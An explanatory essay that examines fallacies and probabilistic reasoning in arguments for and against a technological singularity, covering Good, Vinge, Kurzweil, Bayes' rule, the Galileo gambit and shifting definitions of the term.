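# Fallacies in arguments about the technological singularity

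## What singularity predictions claim and how an argument for one can fail

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast or too strange to foresee. Scientists and science-fiction writers have predicted versions of it since the middle of the twentieth century, and some gave dates. Advocates argue that a singularity is likely, doubters argue that it is not, and each side accuses the other of bad reasoning. It is hard to know whether a singularity will happen. Judging a particular argument for or against one is often easier, but it takes some care about exactly what people have predicted and how evidence bears on a prediction.

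### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The mechanism in most singularity predictions comes from the statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind. He called the machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, and he expected it to transform society "in an unimaginable way".

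Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction author, popularized the term "singularity" in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper he wrote for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He described the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new ...". He saw several routes to it besides AI, including computer networks that "wake up" and biological improvement of the human brain, but he based his date largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. The mathematician John von Neumann had used the word earlier. His colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958 that von Neumann had spoken of accelerating progress that seemed to approach "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge thought that von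 Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind, which Vinge believed would bring only a glut of technical riches unless it led to superhuman intellect, the essential feature of his own singularity.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil described a future period of technological change "so rapid, its impact so deep, that human life will be irreversibly transformed". Starting from measured growth, he estimated that the rate of technical innovation doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring about twenty thousand years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. (Ten decades, each twice as fast as the one before, come to 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024), or about 20,500 years.) In a Q&A about the book, Kurzweil put the singularity in 2045 and predicted that the machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence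 at the time of writing. He also expected people to merge with their machines, so his prediction is much more optimistic than Vinge's.

The debate has changed since 2005, when Kurzweil's main examples of machine intelligence were chess programs and software that read electrocardiograms. In October 2026 Jack Clark, a cofounder of the AI company Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund that AI systems were now more capable than the vast majority of the world's software engineers (*In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*, 2026). He said that Anthropic's researchers produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years, that AI had that year supplied core insights for solutions to long-standing mathematical problems, and that it could increasingly operate laboratory equipment on its own. He concluded that the singularity "has now begun". Elon Musk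 and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said much the same earlier in the year. Kahn reported in *Welcome to the singularity* (2026) that OpenAI posted 722 mathematical papers by a single unreleased model that October, on more than 370 open problems.

### Three claims under one name

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies advanced AI, complained that people conflate three separate ideas when they talk about the singularity. He gave each idea a modest "core" form and a much bolder "strong" form.

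Accelerating change is the idea that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. In its strong form, which Kurzweil defends, the idea is that technology follows smooth curves that let forecasters predict fairly precisely when AI will cross a given threshold. Accelerating change alone is hardly a singularity in the mathematical sense, which is a point where a quantity outgrows every finite limit, as 1/x does when x shrinks toward zero. Exponential growth has no such point, because a quantity that doubles every year is still finite in every year. Kurzweil agrees that growth rates stay finite, and says the change will look like a rupture only to people who have not enhanced their own minds.

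The intelligence explosion is Good's idea that machines design better machines, which then design still better ones. It does not require progress to follow a smooth curve beforehand. The strong form compares the process to a nuclear chain reaction. Suppose each improvement in intelligence makes possible an average of *r* further improvements of the same size. The total from one initial improvement is then 1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … If *r* is 0.5 the total comes to 2, and if *r* is 0.9 it comes to 10, so the process dies out in both cases. For the total to keep growing until physical limits stop it, *r* must be at least 1. The outcome therefore depends on how hard each improvement is compared with the one before, and Good offered no argument about that. He showed that an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, which is compatible with any value of *r* above zero.

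Forethought's more recent *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes feedback through better software, better chip technology and greater chip production. Software feedback has the shortest delays because it only requires training new models, and chip production has the longest because it requires building factories. An explosion might need only software feedback or all three kinds, and its speed would depend on which.

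The last idea is that nobody can foresee the future beyond the singularity. Vinge reported that science-fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future", because their most careful extrapolations ended in something unknowable. The strong form of this idea is that nobody can predict what a superhuman mind will do without being at least as intelligent. Yudkowsky gave the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Someone would have to play as well as Deep Blue to know where it would move. That is true of the moves, but a spectator who could not guess them could still have predicted a strong game, so the example does not fully support the strong form. Kurzweil compared the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary beyond which outsiders cannot see, but pointed out that physicists draw conclusions about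 black holes without visiting one.

The core forms support one another, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute essay notes, but the strong forms tend to conflict. A forecaster who extends the historical growth of computing power to the year 2099, past the arrival of superhuman AI, has to deny that such AI makes the future unpredictable. The same forecaster has to deny that it would speed progress up and so break the curve. The conflict has a practical consequence for anyone weighing arguments. A graph of falling computer prices is decent evidence of accelerating change, much thinner evidence for an intelligence explosion, and close to no evidence that the future is unknowable. An advocate who shows the graph and concludes "therefore the singularity" has left most of the work undone. Clark's announcement needs the same care. By the singularity he meant AI speeding up science until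 people struggle to keep pace, which is a lower bar than the end of the human era. (The computer scientist Amnon Eden has analyzed such differences of definition.)

### Fallacies and weak evidence

A fallacy is an argument whose premises, even if true, do not support its conclusion to the degree claimed. Whether an argument is a fallacy therefore depends partly on how strongly its conclusion is stated. Good's step from "could design even better machines" to "unquestionably" an explosion is a fallacy in this sense, but it would have been a reasonable argument if he had written "possibly".

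Weak evidence is an observation that ought to shift an opinion slightly. People often call an argument fallacious when it rests on weak evidence, and just as often they treat weak evidence as proof. Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, keeps the two apart. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

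The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 raises the odds that the claim is true, and a ratio below 1 lowers them. If the ratio is exactly 1, the observation is not evidence for or against the claim, however striking it may look.

*Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives the example of a medical test. One patient in five is sick, so the odds of sickness are 1 to 4. The test comes back positive for 90 percent of sick patients and 30 percent of healthy ones. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is therefore 90/30, or 3, and the new odds are 3 to 4, a probability of about 43 percent. The positive result more than doubles the probability that the patient is sick, but the patient is still probably healthy. A doctor who concluded from the result that the patient is sick would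 be committing a fallacy, even though the result is good evidence, and it would also be a mistake to ignore the result because it isn't proof.

The starting odds matter as much as the evidence. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare give the example of a condition that affects one person in 15,000 and a sign in the eyes that is ten times as common among people who have the condition as among people who do not. A likelihood ratio of 10 is strong by everyday standards, but the odds that someone with the sign has the condition are still only about 1 to 1,500. Two people can therefore agree about the strength of an argument for a singularity and disagree about whether to believe in one, because they started from different odds. Good was an early advocate of this way of reasoning. In his paper on ultraintelligent machines, he insisted that rational people take account of both the initial probabilities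 and the "weights of evidence" (the logarithms of likelihood ratios), and he complained that most statisticians still disagreed.

If a singularity had begun, the heads of AI companies would quite likely say so, as several did in 2026. But they might well say so even if it hadn't, since they have products to sell and have just watched their systems improve very quickly. The likelihood ratio of their declarations is therefore probably only a little above 1, and because the executives talk to one another, the declarations are not independent evidence. The mathematical results are better evidence, at least for the claim that machines can do research that people had failed to do, because those results would be very unlikely if that claim were false. It is less clear how much they support a runaway of machines designing machines. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is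 already here*, reported an expert's objection that OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, does not prove Altman right. That may be so, but the breach could still raise the odds that he is.

A bad argument for a claim does not make the claim false. Someone who expects rain because he dreamed of it has no reason for his belief, but it may still rain. A worthless argument has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it does not change the odds that the claim is true. However, if able people have searched for decades for a good argument and found only bad ones, their failure is slight evidence against the claim, because a good argument would be easier to find if the claim were true. That inference requires a fair survey of the available arguments, and refuting only the weakest advocate is not enough.

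### Predictions with a date and without one

Evidence bears quite differently on the claims "a singularity will come by 2045" and "a singularity will come some day." Good gave a better-than-even chance that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine by the end of 2000. The absence of such a machine on that date would have been impossible if "by 2000" were true, so the likelihood ratio is zero and the dated claim is refuted. That absence only slightly weakens the claim that someone will build such a machine some day. Because Good was not certain, the miss is also weaker evidence against his judgment than it would otherwise have been.

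A singularity prediction that names no specific year becomes a little less likely as years pass without one. For example, someone might assign a 50 percent chance to a singularity within the next hundred years, with each year equally likely, and a 50 percent chance to there never being one. If twenty years pass without a singularity, the likelihood ratio is 0.8, because those quiet years had an 80 percent chance of occurring if a singularity was coming within the century and were certain if none was ever coming. The odds of a singularity therefore fall from 1:1 to 4:5, or about 44 percent. Without the hundred-year limit, the fall would be smaller, and an advocate who names no period can wait indefinitely with almost no loss of confidence. The lack of a date doesn't make a prediction false or unreasonable, but the passing of time provides so little evidence against it that testing it requires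 other evidence.

The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to Vinge that AI enthusiasts had spent the previous thirty years promising results within thirty years. The period in such a promise restarts with every speaker, so Vinge gave fixed dates. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a window that is still open. He also described what a world without a singularity might look like. Hardware improvement would level off in the early 2000s because engineers would fail to automate the increasingly complex work of design, and progress would end in a kind of golden age. He named the automation of higher and higher-level jobs and the ever faster spread of radical ideas as signs that a singularity was approaching. Signs like these let people test a prediction without waiting for a deadline, even if the prediction is undated.

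A predicted date is of little use without a clear event. Kurzweil predicted that computers would pass the Turing test, in which a machine must make its conversation indistinguishable from a person's, by the end of the 2020s. That prediction can be tested, even if judges disagree about the rules. His prediction of a singularity in 2045 is harder to check. AI Impacts, a research group that examines forecasts about AI, found it unclear why a singularity should arrive just when new machines are a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence, and why the developments he expected in the early 2030s would not already be enough of a transformation. If nobody can say what would have to happen in 2045, advocates could more easily claim afterwards that the prediction came true.

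Advocates have treated doubt as evidence for the prediction, dismissed failed forecasts, and compared doubters to the people who said heavy machines would never fly. They have also extended growth curves far beyond the last measurement, and sometimes changed the meaning of "singularity" partway through an argument. Doubters have rejected the prediction because earlier forecasts failed or because belief in it resembles a religion. Each side also suspects the other of wishful thinking.

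## Doubt as evidence for a prediction, tested by probability theory

Many people disbelieve predictions of a singularity, and advocates have used that disbelief to defend the prediction in several ways. The boldest argument is that the prediction is probably true because people find it incredible. A more familiar one is that people laughed at Galileo and he was right, so this idea, which people are laughing at now, is right too. Other advocates conclude that doubters reject a singularity because the thought of it frightens them. The most careful advocates argue that able critics have attacked the case for a singularity for years without finding a serious flaw, and that this ought to make everyone more confident in it.

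All four arguments start from the fact that people disagree with the advocate, but some are much stronger than others. Disbelief and ridicule usually count slightly against a claim. Fear among the doubters can cancel that evidence, but it is not evidence for the claim. Failed criticism does support the claim it was aimed at, but it is hard to tell whether the criticism failed.

### Who has argued this way

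In a 1964 BBC television program, the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke came close to saying that a true prediction must sound false. He warned that forecasts that sounded reasonable would soon look far too timid, and that an exact description of the future would make everybody laugh. In the same program, he said that computers would start to think within a generation and would eventually "completely outthink their makers" (quoted in O'Toole 2026, *Quote Origin*). Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the magazine *Wired*, condensed Clarke's warning in The Technium's *The Futurist's Dilemma*, writing that people will disbelieve every correct prediction and that any prediction they do believe "will be wrong". The futurist Jim Dator (1995) turned the same idea into a half-joking law in *What Futures Studies Is, and Is Not*: "Any useful idea about the futures should appear to be ridiculous."

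Clarke held that a prediction must sound ridiculous to have any chance of being right, but neither he nor Dator said that sounding ridiculous is enough. Many wrong predictions sound ridiculous too. Dator added that some ridiculed ideas deserve the ridicule, and that futurists must also find evidence to make a ridiculous idea plausible.

The cruder claim, that a singularity is likely because people find it incredible, is easier to find in critics' descriptions of advocates than in advocates' own writing. In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008) wrote of the singularity that "Its bold incredibility pushes aside incredulity", but he named no advocate who had argued this way. Good, Vinge and Kurzweil based their predictions on other grounds. In *The Argument Form "Appeal to Galileo"*, the philosopher Maurice Finocchiaro (2015) doubted that anyone, even astrologers and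 creationists, treats near-universal rejection as a decisive reason to believe something.

People do compare themselves to Galileo, however, often enough that the habit has a name, the Galileo gambit. *The Galileo Gambit* (2005), a post by the medical blogger Orac, discusses promoters of alternative medicine who invoke Galileo and Ignaz Semmelweis, the physician whose colleagues rejected his ideas about antiseptics. Marianne Doury, a French scholar of argumentation, had already studied the comparison in about thirty debates on astrology, homeopathy and similar subjects, broadcast on French television between 1988 and 1993. According to Finocchiaro, she found that speakers cast themselves as Galileo and their opponents as the Inquisition. Some concluded that the audience should accept their claims. Others asked the audience only to suspend judgment until later research settled the matter.

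Advocates of a singularity tend to argue that doubt is weak evidence against their prediction, not that it is evidence for it. In *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued that human-level AI was probably centuries away. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that flight and atomic energy had still looked fifty years off or impossible when they were only five years off. He concluded that how difficult a technology feels is a poor guide to when it will arrive.

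### One hundred radical predictions

A small invented example is enough to test whether doubt can be a good sign. Suppose that forecasters make 100 radical predictions and that 10 of them are true. People doubt most radical predictions whatever their merits, but they doubt false ones a little more often. Say they doubt 80 percent of the true predictions and 95 percent of the false ones. The predictions then divide up as follows, on average:

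| | People doubt it | People accept it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True predictions | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| False predictions | 85.5 | 4.5 | 90 |
| All predictions | 93.5 | 6.5 | 100 |
| Chance of truth | 8.6% | 31% | 10% |

Before anyone reacts, a prediction picked at random has a 10 percent chance of being true. Doubt lowers that chance to 8/93.5, or 8.6 percent, and acceptance raises it to 2/6.5, or about 31 percent. The likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84, for doubt and 0.20/0.05, or 4, for acceptance. Acceptance is much stronger evidence than doubt here because it is much rarer.

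The particular percentages do not matter much. Doubt is evidence against a prediction whenever people doubt false predictions more often than true ones, which only requires them to be slightly better than chance at telling the two apart.

Someone who dismisses a singularity merely because most people find it incredible also overreaches, since doubt in the example lowers a prediction's probability by less than one and a half percentage points. A doubted prediction is improbable mainly because nine in ten radical predictions in the example are false. The speakers in Doury's debates who asked their audience only to suspend judgment therefore had a point, at least against opponents who offered nothing but disbelief.

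The Galileo gambit is tempting because it resembles a true claim. In the example, people doubted 80 percent of the true predictions, so a historian could accurately report that most great ideas met with disbelief. The gambit depends on the reverse claim, that most ideas that meet with disbelief are great, but 8.6 percent of the doubted predictions were true. This mistake, which statisticians call transposing the conditional, is to confuse the probability of doubt given truth with the probability of truth given doubt. The two can differ greatly when most claims are false.

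Memory makes the two numbers easier to confuse. Historians retell the story of Galileo, but hardly anyone retells the stories of people who were rightly laughed at. Someone who remembers all 8 doubted predictions that came true, but only 2 of the roughly 85 that didn't, will recall 10 doubted predictions, 8 of which came true. Science or Not's *Persecuted prophets and maligned mavericks* (2012) quotes the astronomer Carl Sagan, who pointed to the missing cases in 1979. He granted that people had laughed at Columbus, the steamboat builder Robert Fulton and the Wright brothers, but added that "they also laughed at Bozo the Clown."

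Doury suggested another way to write out the gambit: if an idea belonged to a coming scientific revolution, most scientists would reject it today; most scientists do reject it; therefore, it belongs to a coming revolution. The conclusion does not follow, because scientists also reject ideas that are simply wrong. Finocchiaro thought the argument might keep a little force, depending on how many other explanations of the rejection were available. The likelihood ratio expresses the same idea mathematically. He also thought critics are too quick to accuse people of this mistake. Most people who invoke Galileo cite similarities besides unpopularity, and the fair response is to check whether they hold.

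Finocchiaro describes at length the career of the French immunologist Jacques Benveniste, who made a doubted claim that could be checked. In 1988 Benveniste and twelve co-authors reported in the journal *Nature* that a substance still triggered a reaction in blood cells after they had diluted it tenfold as many as 120 times. After about 24 such dilutions, a liter of the solution would probably contain a single molecule of the substance. Specialists found the result incredible. A team chosen by the journal watched Benveniste's laboratory reproduce it, then had the researchers repeat the work without knowing how dilute each sample was, and the effect disappeared. Benveniste never accepted the verdict and increasingly saw himself as a new Galileo. He did face real disbelief, as Galileo had, but the test with unlabeled samples came much closer than that disbelief to settling whether the effect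 existed.

### When doubt could count in favor

Doubt raises the probability of a claim only if people doubt true claims of that kind more often than false ones. For example, a company whose product makes people ill might deny accurate reports more fiercely than obviously false ones, which it can ignore. Its denials would then be evidence that the product is harmful.

According to Dator, new technologies permit new behavior and new values, and because people judge these by the values they already hold, much of the real future at first strikes them as obscene or stupid. If he is right, people might doubt accurate descriptions of the far future more often than tame, inaccurate ones. But people also doubt bizarre forecasts that are false, and for every bizarre thing that happens, forecasters can describe a great many equally bizarre things that never will. Clarke may well have been right that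 the future will contain things that sound absurd now, but it does not follow that any particular absurd-sounding prediction will come true.

Even if Clarke's dictum held without exception, it would give advocates almost no support. Suppose that people doubt every true radical prediction and 95 percent of the false ones. Doubt then raises a prediction's chance of being true from 10 percent to about 10.5 percent. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.95, or about 1.05, which is the highest possible when people doubt 95 percent of false predictions, because the probability of doubting a true one cannot exceed 1. For doubt to be strong evidence for a singularity, advocates would have to show that people believe most false predictions of the same kind.

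### Why doubt and acceptance cannot both confirm a prediction

An advocate who does count doubt as support also has to count acceptance as evidence against the prediction. The proof takes a few lines. Let H be the prediction and let E be the event that people doubt it, so that "not E" means that they accept it. P(H) is the probability of H, and P(H|E) is the probability of H once E has happened. Every true prediction is one that people either doubt or accept, so

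P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not E) × P(not E)

P(E) and P(not E) add up to 1. Subtracting P(H) from both sides therefore gives

0 = [P(H|E) − P(H)] × P(E) + [P(H|not E) − P(H)] × P(not E)

Each pair of square brackets contains the change in the probability of H after one of the two reactions. If both reactions are possible, one change can be positive only if the other is negative. In the example of the 100 predictions, doubt occurs 93.5 percent of the time and lowers the probability that a prediction is true by 1.44 percentage points. Acceptance occurs 6.5 percent of the time and raises it by 20.8 points. Multiplying each change by how often it occurs gives a decrease of 1.35 points and an increase of 1.35 points, which cancel.

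Yudkowsky called this law "conservation of expected evidence" in his essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007). His main example is from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and published an attack on their trials in 1631. Accusers took a wicked life as proof of witchcraft, but also a virtuous one, since witches try to appear virtuous. They treated both fear and the absence of fear as proof of guilt. Someone who watched a single trial would have heard only one argument from each pair and might have found it plausible, but Spee attended many trials and heard both. Yudkowsky concluded that people should write down their predictions in advance, as scientists do, because this makes it harder to claim afterwards that every outcome was a success.

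By the same law, an advocate who counts doubt as evidence for the singularity must count acceptance as evidence against it. If the percentages in the example were reversed, so that people doubted 95 percent of true predictions and 80 percent of false ones, doubt would raise the chance that a prediction was true from 10 percent to 11.7 percent, but acceptance would lower it to 2.7 percent. An advocate who grew more confident because people doubted the singularity in 2005 should therefore have grown less confident in 2026, when the heads of AI companies announced that it had begun.

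The law applies only to reactions that exclude one another and together cover every possibility. People can also ignore a prediction, so an advocate could consistently count both applause and ridicule as good signs, on the grounds that worthless ideas usually attract no attention. Silence would then have to count as a bad sign. Similarly, an advocate may count both scorn from specialists and excitement among the public in the prediction's favor, as long as approval from specialists and boredom among the public would each have counted against it.

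Probability theory constrains doubters too. In *Singularity Schtick*, published in Scientific American, the science writer John Horgan rejected the suggestion that people should take the singularity seriously because smart, accomplished people believe in it. He wrote that he knew smart, accomplished Catholics and Buddhists, and their faith did not make resurrection or reincarnation any more credible. His argument is defensible if people would be equally likely to believe in a singularity whether or not one was coming. Their belief would then have a likelihood ratio of 1, so it would not be evidence either way. But the disbelief of equally smart people would also have a ratio of 1, and doubters could not appeal to it. A doubter who dismisses the believers this way and then adds that most experts are unconvinced is therefore inconsistent. Horgan avoided this inconsistency because he based his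 own skepticism on other grounds.

### Doubters who are afraid

Alan Turing gave the appeal to fear its best-known name. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replied to a series of objections to the idea that machines could think. He used the name "Heads in the Sand" for the hope that machines cannot think because the "consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful". He suspected that most people who consider the question feel something like this, and he expected the feeling to be strong in intellectuals, who value the power of thought more than others do and are more inclined to base their belief in human superiority on it. He did not think the objection substantial enough to need refuting, and suggested that "Consolation would be more appropriate".

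Turing did not treat people's dread of thinking machines as evidence that machines would think. He also replied separately to better objections, from mathematical logic, from consciousness and from the structure of the nervous system. Some later advocates have relied more heavily on attributing doubt to fear. One reader of Nordmann's article told him that he was benefiting from exponential change and could not take his head out of the sand to face it. Transpolitica's *Denying the Singularity*, a chapter from a book by the futurist David Wood, traces some of the criticism to a fear of death and of humanity becoming irrelevant. Wood believes this fear makes critics receptive to weak arguments, such as the claim that people could always unplug a dangerous AI. He also writes that the case for a singularity has to stand up rationally, and that people need to assess it without letting fears or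 desires interfere.

If Wood is right about the fear, doubt is weaker evidence against a prediction. In the example of the 100 predictions, doubt lowered the chance of truth from 10 percent to 8.6 percent because people doubted false predictions more often than true ones. Frightened people might doubt a prediction whether it was true or false. If everyone who doubts is like that, the likelihood ratio of doubt is exactly 1, and the chance of truth returns to 10 percent. If half of the population is frightened and doubts everything, while the other half reacts as before, the whole population doubts 90 percent of true predictions and 97.5 percent of false ones. The chance that a doubted prediction is true is then 9.3 percent. The more of the doubt an advocate can attribute to fear, the closer this chance gets to 10 percent, but it never goes higher.

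This may be why the argument feels more powerful than it is. Someone who lowered their estimate of the prediction's probability to 8.6 percent because of the skeptics, and then learns that the skeptics doubted it only out of fear, should become more confident. But that increase only reverses the earlier reduction. It would be a mistake for someone who never lowered their estimate to raise it for the same reason.

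The essay *One Man's Modus Ponens* quotes the computer scientist Gary Drescher's distinction between countering an argument and invalidating it. Countering it means giving another argument for the opposite conclusion, while invalidating it only means showing that one of its steps or premises fails. An advocate who exposes the doubters' fear has at best invalidated the argument "most people doubt it, so it is probably false", and still needs a reason to believe that a singularity is coming.

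The diagnosis also does not fit every doubter. Aaronson wrote that he would hesitate for about five seconds before pressing a button to rid the world of death, and that he would salute machines that made humanity obsolete, if they could argue for their rights with originality and wit. He still expected human-level AI to take many more centuries or millennia. That guess now looks far too cautious, but dread can hardly have caused it. He conceded that emotion and experience colored his perceptions as much as Kurzweil's. A doubter could equally say that advocates believe in a singularity because they hope to live forever. The same arithmetic would apply, since their hope might explain their belief without making a singularity any less likely than it was at the start.

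It is also seldom clear that fear explains the doubt. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I.* suggested that nobody in power seemed to care about the singularity because people might be unwilling to accept hard truths, or because they might recognize the idea as science fiction. Both explanations fit the indifference equally well. To discount it, an advocate needs independent evidence that fear is causing it, such as a finding that people who are more afraid of thinking machines are less likely to expect them.

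### Critics who keep failing

The best argument from doubt treats critics' failure to refute a case as evidence for it. Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician who studies the risks of AI, made this argument in *The failure of counter-arguments argument* (2013). A reader who finds a case persuasive, whether it comes from Karl Marx, a creationist or Yudkowsky, may have missed a subtle flaw, and there is no experiment to test predictions about advanced AI. But experts on the other side know the subject and badly want to find a flaw. If they attack the case repeatedly and fail, Armstrong argued, their failure is "good Bayesian evidence" that the case is sound, though not proof.

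Armstrong was writing about the danger from advanced AI, which is a narrower matter than a singularity, but his reasoning applies to both. It is consistent with the law of conservation of expected evidence, which he cited explicitly. Successful criticism would have lowered his confidence, so failed criticism has to raise it. He judged that 30 percent of the strength of the case for AI risk came from the argument itself and 70 percent from the failure of the counter-arguments. He added that the second share would have been larger if the most prominent people in AI had already tried seriously to refute the argument. The split was his personal impression, and he gave no calculation for it.

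How strongly failed criticism supports an argument depends almost entirely on how likely the critics were to find a flaw if one existed. Some invented numbers illustrate this. Suppose an argument is as likely to be sound as flawed. Good critics fail to damage a sound argument 90 percent of the time (in the other 10 percent they mislead their audience) and a flawed one only 30 percent of the time. A failed attack then has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises the chance that the argument is sound from 50 to 75 percent. If the critics merely glance at the argument, they may fail to damage a flawed one 80 percent of the time. The ratio then drops to about 1.1, and the chance that the argument is sound rises only to 53 percent.

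Several replies to Armstrong's post suggest reasons why critics might miss a flaw. One reader pointed out that the case for AI risk was scattered through long and inconvenient texts, so good critiques might be lacking only because few outsiders had read it. Another thought that if a hundred experts made the same mistaken objection, the later ones would add very little. Someone answered that the repetition would be informative, because it would suggest that the experts had nothing better. The first reader replied that an obvious but slightly wrong objection might satisfy everyone and keep them from looking further. That seems right, so a hundred copies of one objection provide far less evidence than a few independent attempts.

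Aaronson had raised a more general difficulty five years earlier. He wrote that the "argument from absence of counterarguments" becomes weaker for predictions about the more distant future, because people may discover a completely unexpected reason why the goal made no sense. The decisive objection to uploading a human brain, for example, might depend on undiscovered facts about neuroscience. Today's critics would then fail to refute the prediction whether it was right or wrong, so the likelihood ratio of their failure would be close to 1. He applied the same caution to quantum computers, his own field. His point applies much more strongly to Kurzweil's forecasts for the end of the century than to predictions about the next few years of AI, where critics can already examine working systems.

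The argument also requires people who lack the expertise to find a flaw themselves to judge whether expert critics have found one. Armstrong reported that he could answer most objections by rephrasing essentially the same argument with a different emphasis, and that doing so became formulaic. He took this as a sign of the argument's strength. But he had also written that an argument is probably flawed if its defenders keep patching it, and an outsider may find it hard to tell a new emphasis from a patch. When a reader challenged him, he agreed that whether the critics had failed was a judgment call.

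Armstrong's readers also raised the reverse argument, which one of them called "Failure to Convince". If experts' inability to refute a case is evidence for it, then advocates' inability to persuade the experts is evidence against it. Armstrong agreed, again citing the conservation law, because universal agreement among experts would have made him more confident. But he called it a small worry, since he saw many reasons to suspect that the experts were not being rational about AI risk. The economist Robin Hanson was the only person he could name who had seriously engaged with the arguments and still rejected them.

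That reply also weakens the evidence for the case. If most experts looked at it only carelessly, their continued doubt is weak evidence against it, but their failure to find a flaw is also only weak evidence for it. Armstrong could avoid this problem by describing the experts as committed opponents, like a defense lawyer who searches hard for holes in the prosecution's case but never admits that the client is guilty. If such experts found no flaw, that would be strong evidence for the case, and their continued doubt would be hardly any evidence against it. But they would have to have actually searched for flaws, and Armstrong could point to only one person who clearly had.

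### Who is left to judge the arguments

The economist Philip Trammell has described a process that makes criticism of an unusual claim appear to fail whether or not the claim is true. People hear a first round of arguments for the claim, and how compelling each person finds them depends partly on their real strength and partly on chance. Those who are unconvinced leave, while those who are impressed stay for the next round, in which the advocates answer their remaining objections. After several rounds, nearly everyone who knows the whole case believes it, because nearly everyone who would have rejected it has left.

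For example, suppose that 1,000 people encounter a case with five steps, and that 30 percent of those who reach each step reject it and leave. After the first step 700 people remain, then 490, 343, 240 and finally 168. All 168 people who studied the whole case accept it, but this unanimity is misleading because 83 percent of the original group rejected some part of it. The believers can also answer each person who left, because 70 percent of the people who considered the same step accepted it, so each doubter seems to have rejected something that most people can see is fine. If advocates could make a random sample of people sit through the entire case, most of the sample would end up unpersuaded.

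This weakens Armstrong's argument, because a critic who could have found the flaw in the fifth step may have found the second unconvincing and stopped reading. Published objections will therefore mostly concern the early steps, and their failure is little evidence that the later steps are sound, since few hostile readers have examined those. The claim may still be true, because a sound but difficult argument would also drive critics away. But agreement among the people who know the case best is weaker evidence than it seems. Capable skeptics would provide better evidence if someone paid or persuaded them to read the whole case.

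In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay he republished in 2019, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander recalled reading Immanuel Velikovsky, whose *Ages in Chaos* proposed a drastic revision of ancient history. The book seemed obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals and could not believe he had been so foolish, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals, which made him feel silly for having doubted Velikovsky. This went on for several more rounds, until he read similar writers. Their theories seemed just as well proven as Velikovsky's but contradicted one another, so at least some of the arguments that had convinced him had to be wrong.

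Alexander concluded that he could not tell good arguments from bad ones in ancient history. If false arguments sound as convincing to someone as true ones, the likelihood ratio of "this sounds convincing" is 1 for that person, who should therefore keep the starting odds. Alexander called this attitude epistemic learned helplessness and chose to accept what professors of archaeology say. Armstrong's test would not help a reader in his position either. Whichever author he had read last, that author's opponents appeared to have failed, so his verdict on the critics depended on where he stopped reading.

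By the same reasoning, someone who cannot judge the case for a singularity probably cannot judge a polished refutation of it, and should not change their beliefs much in response to either. How much they should change them depends on the person and the subject. Alexander trusted his own reason in most matters, and thought himself unable to judge only notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knew little about. A programmer need not distrust their own judgment about software as much as their judgment about Bronze Age Egypt.

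Alexander also saw a drawback to everyone taking this attitude. People who never learned it are more likely to become followers of Velikovsky, or terrorists, but he thought they were also the only people who can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong. A reader who keeps to the starting odds because all the arguments sound equally good can still learn from evidence that does not depend on anyone's skill at arguing, such as whether a forecast of a specific event on a specific date comes true.

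## Shifting definitions and multi-step arguments

People's reactions to an argument for a singularity are at best indirect evidence about whether it is sound, but readers can also check its logic directly. Most of the errors, on both sides of the debate, are either words that change meaning partway through an argument or mistakes about how probabilities combine over a series of steps.

### One word for several claims

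Equivocation is the fallacy of using a word in one sense in the premises and another in the conclusion. An advocate asked for evidence of the singularity might say that machines improve every year and will keep improving, which few doubters would deny. If the advocate then concludes that the singularity is coming, and means a sudden break in history, that evidence supports only a much more modest claim.

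Arguments about the singularity can easily shift between definitions because the word has several. David Wood distinguished four uses in an article meant to clear up the confusion (Wood 2023, *The Singularity*). At Singularity University, it means roughly the disruption that occurs when a new technology overtakes an old one, as digital photography overtook film. Singularities of this kind have already happened many times. The other three uses are Kurzweil's transformation of human life, the arrival of AI that pushes humans into second place, and Vinge's future that nobody can foresee. However, Wood opens the article by describing the singularity as the creation of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the general abilities of a human, which is not one of his four uses. An AGI could equal humans without surpassing them. Wood goes on to argue that an AGI would soon improve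 itself far beyond human level, but that is a further prediction, which a definition cannot establish.

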